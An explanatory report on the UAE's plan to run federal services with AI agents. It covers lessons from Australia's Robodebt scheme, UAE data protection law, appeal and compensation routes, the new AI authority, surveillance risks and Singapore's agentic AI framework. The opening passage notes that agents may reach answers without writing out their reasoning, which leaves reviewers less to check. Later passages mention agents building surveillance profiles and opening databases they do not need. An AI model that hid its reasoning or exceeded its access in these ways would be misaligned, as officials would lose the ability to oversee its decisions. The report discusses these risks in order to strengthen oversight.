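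Airports keep screeners alert by occasionally adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and checking who notices. A ministry could do the same by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations into officials' approval queue and stopping them before they take effect. If officials miss half of the planted errors, the ministry knows that its approval step is weaker than it appears.

Agents may also leave reviewers with less to examine, because a model can sometimes solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning.

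### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt made wrong decisions about hundreds of thousands of people. The system, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, tried to recover welfare benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages.

#### How a yearly income became a false debt

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the welfare agency's system divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If that average was higher than what the person had reported, the system flagged them as having under-reported. They then had to prove otherwise or receive a bill.

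Take a student who works full time for half the year, then studies for the other half with no wages. While studying, she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights of work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights of study | A$0 | A$1,000 |
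| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

She reports her income correctly and is entitled to the full A$500 in each fortnight of study. The system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, which would cut her benefit by A$400, to A$100. Over 13 fortnights it calculates a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness in the later inquiry, wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year do not match.

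The scheme might have done much less harm if officials had asked employers for payslips before claiming a debt. The agency had used averaging before, but rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, and because the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, some needed payslips more than five years old.

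Many could not respond at all. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* lists disadvantage, disability and distress among the reasons. The agency was supposed to mark vulnerable people's files so it could leave them out or give them more help, but these markers often lapsed.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimated that the Australian government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

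#### Why it took four years to stop

Before the scheme began, government lawyers in the social services department had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

By the end of 2016 the press and the public were heavily criticising the scheme, and the agency paused it in January 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

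Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal ruled against income averaging in many cases, Community Legal Centres Australia noted, but the agency kept using it against everyone else. The government announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the method broke the law. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

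The Robodebt royal commission published its report in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that the scheme was flawed from the outset. Its results were often inaccurate, its method did not follow the calculation that the law required, and its demands caused suffering to recipients and their families. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reported that some people took their own lives.

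#### Who paid

The government refunded the money it had collected on averaged debts, and a first class action won victims about A$112 million in 2022. Evidence from the royal commission then led to a second settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

About 125,000 people had registered to share in the settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had repaid a false debt, and up to A$50,000 for those who could show an injury, such as a psychiatric illness. The government admitted no liability. Claimants who asked for an individual assessment should start receiving money in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

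The affair has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily reported. That exceeds the A$1.73 billion in debts the system wrongly raised.

Few officials faced personal consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the department helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission sent neither case to prosecutors because the key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

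#### What carries over to AI agents

A modern agent would probably not make Robodebt's mistake. It could identify a student who had reported no wages during term and request her payslips from the right months.

In one respect, though, Robodebt was easier to correct than a faulty agent would be. Its error was the same every time, so a lawyer could find it by reading the rule, and the government could later identify every debt that relied on averaging. An agent might confuse two factories because of an unusual phrase in one lease. The ministry couldn't work out from a written rule which other factories the agent had confused, so it would have to search detailed logs of what the agent read and did.

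The clearest lesson for the UAE is about the burden of proof. If the tax auditing agent wrongly marks an invoice as invalid and the factory has to disprove it, the factory is in the same position as the student. Having an auditor check the original documents before any demand is sent would prevent most such cases, whatever technology is used.

Officials in the UAE also face pressure similar to that in Australia. Australian officials wanted budget savings, and UAE federal ministers want to meet a deadline that the prime minister will assess them on. In both cases, anyone who reports that a system is unlawful or inaccurate brings unwelcome news.

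The two countries differ more in how they correct such errors. Australia had a critical press, a class action, a change of government and an inquiry with power to question former ministers, and it still took more than four years to abandon the method. The UAE has no competitive national elections, and its cybercrime law discourages public criticism. A foreign employee whose residence depends on the government may also prefer to pay a small false bill rather than dispute it. The UAE's leaders can change a bad procedure very fast once they know about it, but they are less likely to hear about it from outside the government.

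### Data protection law and government records

The UAE's federal data protection law gives people a right to have a human review an automated decision, but it does not apply to the government.

The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) took effect in January 2022. Article 18 lets people object to decisions that result from automated processing, especially those with legal or harmful effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has consented or another law requires the processing. If the person asks, the organisation must include a human in reviewing the decision.

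Article 2 excludes "government data", governmental entities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. So the accountant from Sharjah can ask for a human review if a private recruitment company's software rejects him, but this law gives him no such right if a federal AI agent rejects his wife's visa. It also doesn't require the ministry to tell him which decisions about him were automated, although Article 13 requires private organisations to do so on request.

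How the law applies to the 17 partners is less clear. It covers companies, including state-owned ones, but does not define "government data". If a cloud company stores visa files for a ministry, the law would probably cover the company's own customer data but not those files.

Singapore, like the UAE, excludes public agencies from its data protection law, and Singapore's agencies follow separate rules. Dubai Media Office says the UAE's April policy on sharing data between government bodies is supposed to safeguard privacy, but the official description does not mention a right to human review or a body that people could complain to.

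The law has been hard to use even against private companies. The government was due to issue detailed regulations within six months of the 2021 decree, and companies would then have had six months to comply. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data*, a June 2026 briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported that the regulations had still not appeared. The Data Office, which was meant to receive complaints, had never become fully operational. Enforcement is more active in two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, which have their own data laws and commissioners.

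### Contesting a decision and claiming compensation

People can still challenge federal decisions under other laws. Federal courts can annul an administrative decision, and a claimant usually has 60 days to file. In tax cases, a business first asks the Federal Tax Authority to reconsider, then objects to a disputes committee and finally goes to court, normally with 40 business days for each step. The committee generally requires the business to pay the disputed tax first, so the factory might have to pay 100,000 dirhams before anyone outside the authority looked at the agent's mistake.

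These routes exist for decisions by officials, and agents could make them harder to use. An applicant needs to know that a decision has been made, and when. If Mira tells the accountant in a chat that it "could not complete" the visa renewal, he may not realise that this is a refusal and the appeal period may have started. He also needs the reasons, because "the system could not verify the address" is much harder to contest than "the lease names a different company".

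Each refusal should therefore include the evidence the agent relied on, a deadline for appeal and the name of an official who can change the decision. The government could introduce this through Mira for all federal bodies at once, which would be one of the best uses of a single assistant.

Anyone seeking compensation has to claim against the ministry, the supplier or an official, because an agent has no money and is not a legal person. Neither the April announcement nor the official text on the new AI authority specifies who would pay. General civil law on harm and the ministries' contracts may cover many cases, but a court might have to decide how they apply to an agent that chose its own steps.

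The fairest rule would let the applicant claim from the ministry, which could then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. The factory owner chose neither the model nor the company that installed it, and would find it almost impossible to prove which part of the system had failed.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who works closest to an automated system and takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An official who clicks "approve" on an agent's decisions is easy to blame because their name is in the log, and they are in this position if they have five minutes per file and a manager who watches the queue.

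The minister is better placed to answer for an agent's wrong decisions, because a minister or agency head already leads each government body's agentic AI team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. The prime minister could ask that person to report the number of wrong decisions as well as the number of agents, though someone else should count them.

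### The AI and Data Authority

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is the most obvious body to answer when an agent gets a decision wrong, because it must already make federal entities comply with AI standards. It reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office. It has also absorbed the Data Office, so it should inherit responsibility for complaints under the data protection law. Morgan Lewis expects it to finish the missing regulations.

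But the same authority also has to promote AI. Its tasks include raising the digital economy's share of national output, running AI-powered data platforms, and overseeing the design and delivery of digital services. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* calls this a "dual mandate" to speed up adoption and keep public trust. The authority's chairman, Omar Sultan Al Olama, also oversaw the work on FedAI.

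Combining these roles helps because the people who write the standards understand the systems and can build a rule into FedAI without negotiating with another agency. The weakness is that if an agent on FedAI sent thousands of false bills, the authority would have to investigate a platform that its own chairman helped to create, while he shared responsibility for meeting the programme's deadline.

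A small independent unit could solve this without another reorganisation. It would need access to the agents' logs, the power to suspend an agent, and permission to publish its findings. It should report to someone who is not responsible for the 50% target, which rules out most of the people who run the project. The state audit office might be suitable.

### Possible harm and surveillance

The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classes the April plan as an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an "incident", which requires actual harm. AI software wrote the classification from news reports, and according to the page, it should not be treated as the official view of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The label fits an announcement that described no working system,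 but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the plan is.

Rights groups' worries about surveillance in the UAE predate the project. In 2016 the research group Citizen Lab reported that someone had tried to install Pegasus spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and it linked the attempt to the government. The authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017, and he has been in prison since. Before the COP28 climate summit in Dubai in 2023, Human Rights Watch warned that the government monitored public spaces, internet activity and people's devices. The allegations about G42 and the ToTok app also concern surveillance.

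The government has rejected such accusations. In 2021 its foreign ministry called reports that the UAE had used spyware against journalists and others "categorically false". Officials emphasise secure infrastructure and privacy when discussing the agentic project.

Agents would make surveillance easier if the government chose to use them for it. An official who wants to know where someone works, travels and sees a doctor may now need help from several ministries, and each request gives someone a chance to ask why. An agent with access to all those records could put together a profile in minutes. The government can already watch a single activist without FedAI, but shared records and agents could make it practical to look at everyone.

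The same connections allow Mira to renew a visa without asking for a lease, so the government cannot simply avoid them. It can limit what each agent may open, and it can record every search. Estonia also lets residents check online, for much of their data, which public bodies have looked at it. A similar page in Mira would help people notice misuse by individual officials, although security agencies would almost certainly be exempt.

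### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has published detailed guidance on many of these problems. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), released in January, is for any organisation that uses agents. An update on 20 May added case studies, including some on automation bias and on systems with several agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

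The January version starts from the premise that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale" and distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The factory licence shows how they differ.

| Level | In the factory's case |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | An official approves each step |
| Agent and human collaborate | An official approves important steps, such as changing the register, and can take over at any time |
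| Agent operates, human approves | An official approves only critical steps, such as a refusal |
| Agent operates, human observes | The agent renews or refuses alone, and staff may check afterwards |

The principle "Human leads, AI enables" could describe any of the first three levels, and perhaps the fourth. The UAE could make it much clearer by publishing the level of each federal service.

IMDA advises organisations to decide which agent actions need a person's approval based on the possible harm. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, for actions that are hard to reverse, such as making payments or deleting records, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't need for its job. Approval requests should be short and clear, because people rarely read long logs carefully. IMDA also tells organisations to train the people who approve and to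 audit regularly whether their oversight still works. This advice fits the evidence on automation bias better than a general promise to involve a human.

It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. An official should not be able to give an agent more access than the official has. If the factory's renewal went wrong, the ministry could then see which agent changed the record and which department was responsible for that agent.

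Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent is still accountable even if other companies supplied the model and the tools. It should settle security, data protection and performance guarantees in its contracts, and reconsider the project if there are gaps. For a ministry on FedAI, that would mean agreeing with the partner before launch on who keeps the logs and who fixes faults.

The framework has two limits as a model for the UAE. It is guidance for organisations, so it does not give people a right to appeal or to compensation. It was also written for companies as much as for governments. A company's customers can often go to a competitor if they dislike how it uses agents, but a factory owner who needs a licence from a ministry cannot.

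The UAE's AI authority could go further because it can set binding standards for federal entities. It could require a ministry to tell applicants when an agent has made a decision and to have an official decide every appeal. It could also require the ministry, when one person wins an appeal, to look for everyone else the system treated the same way, which would have shortened Robodebt by years.
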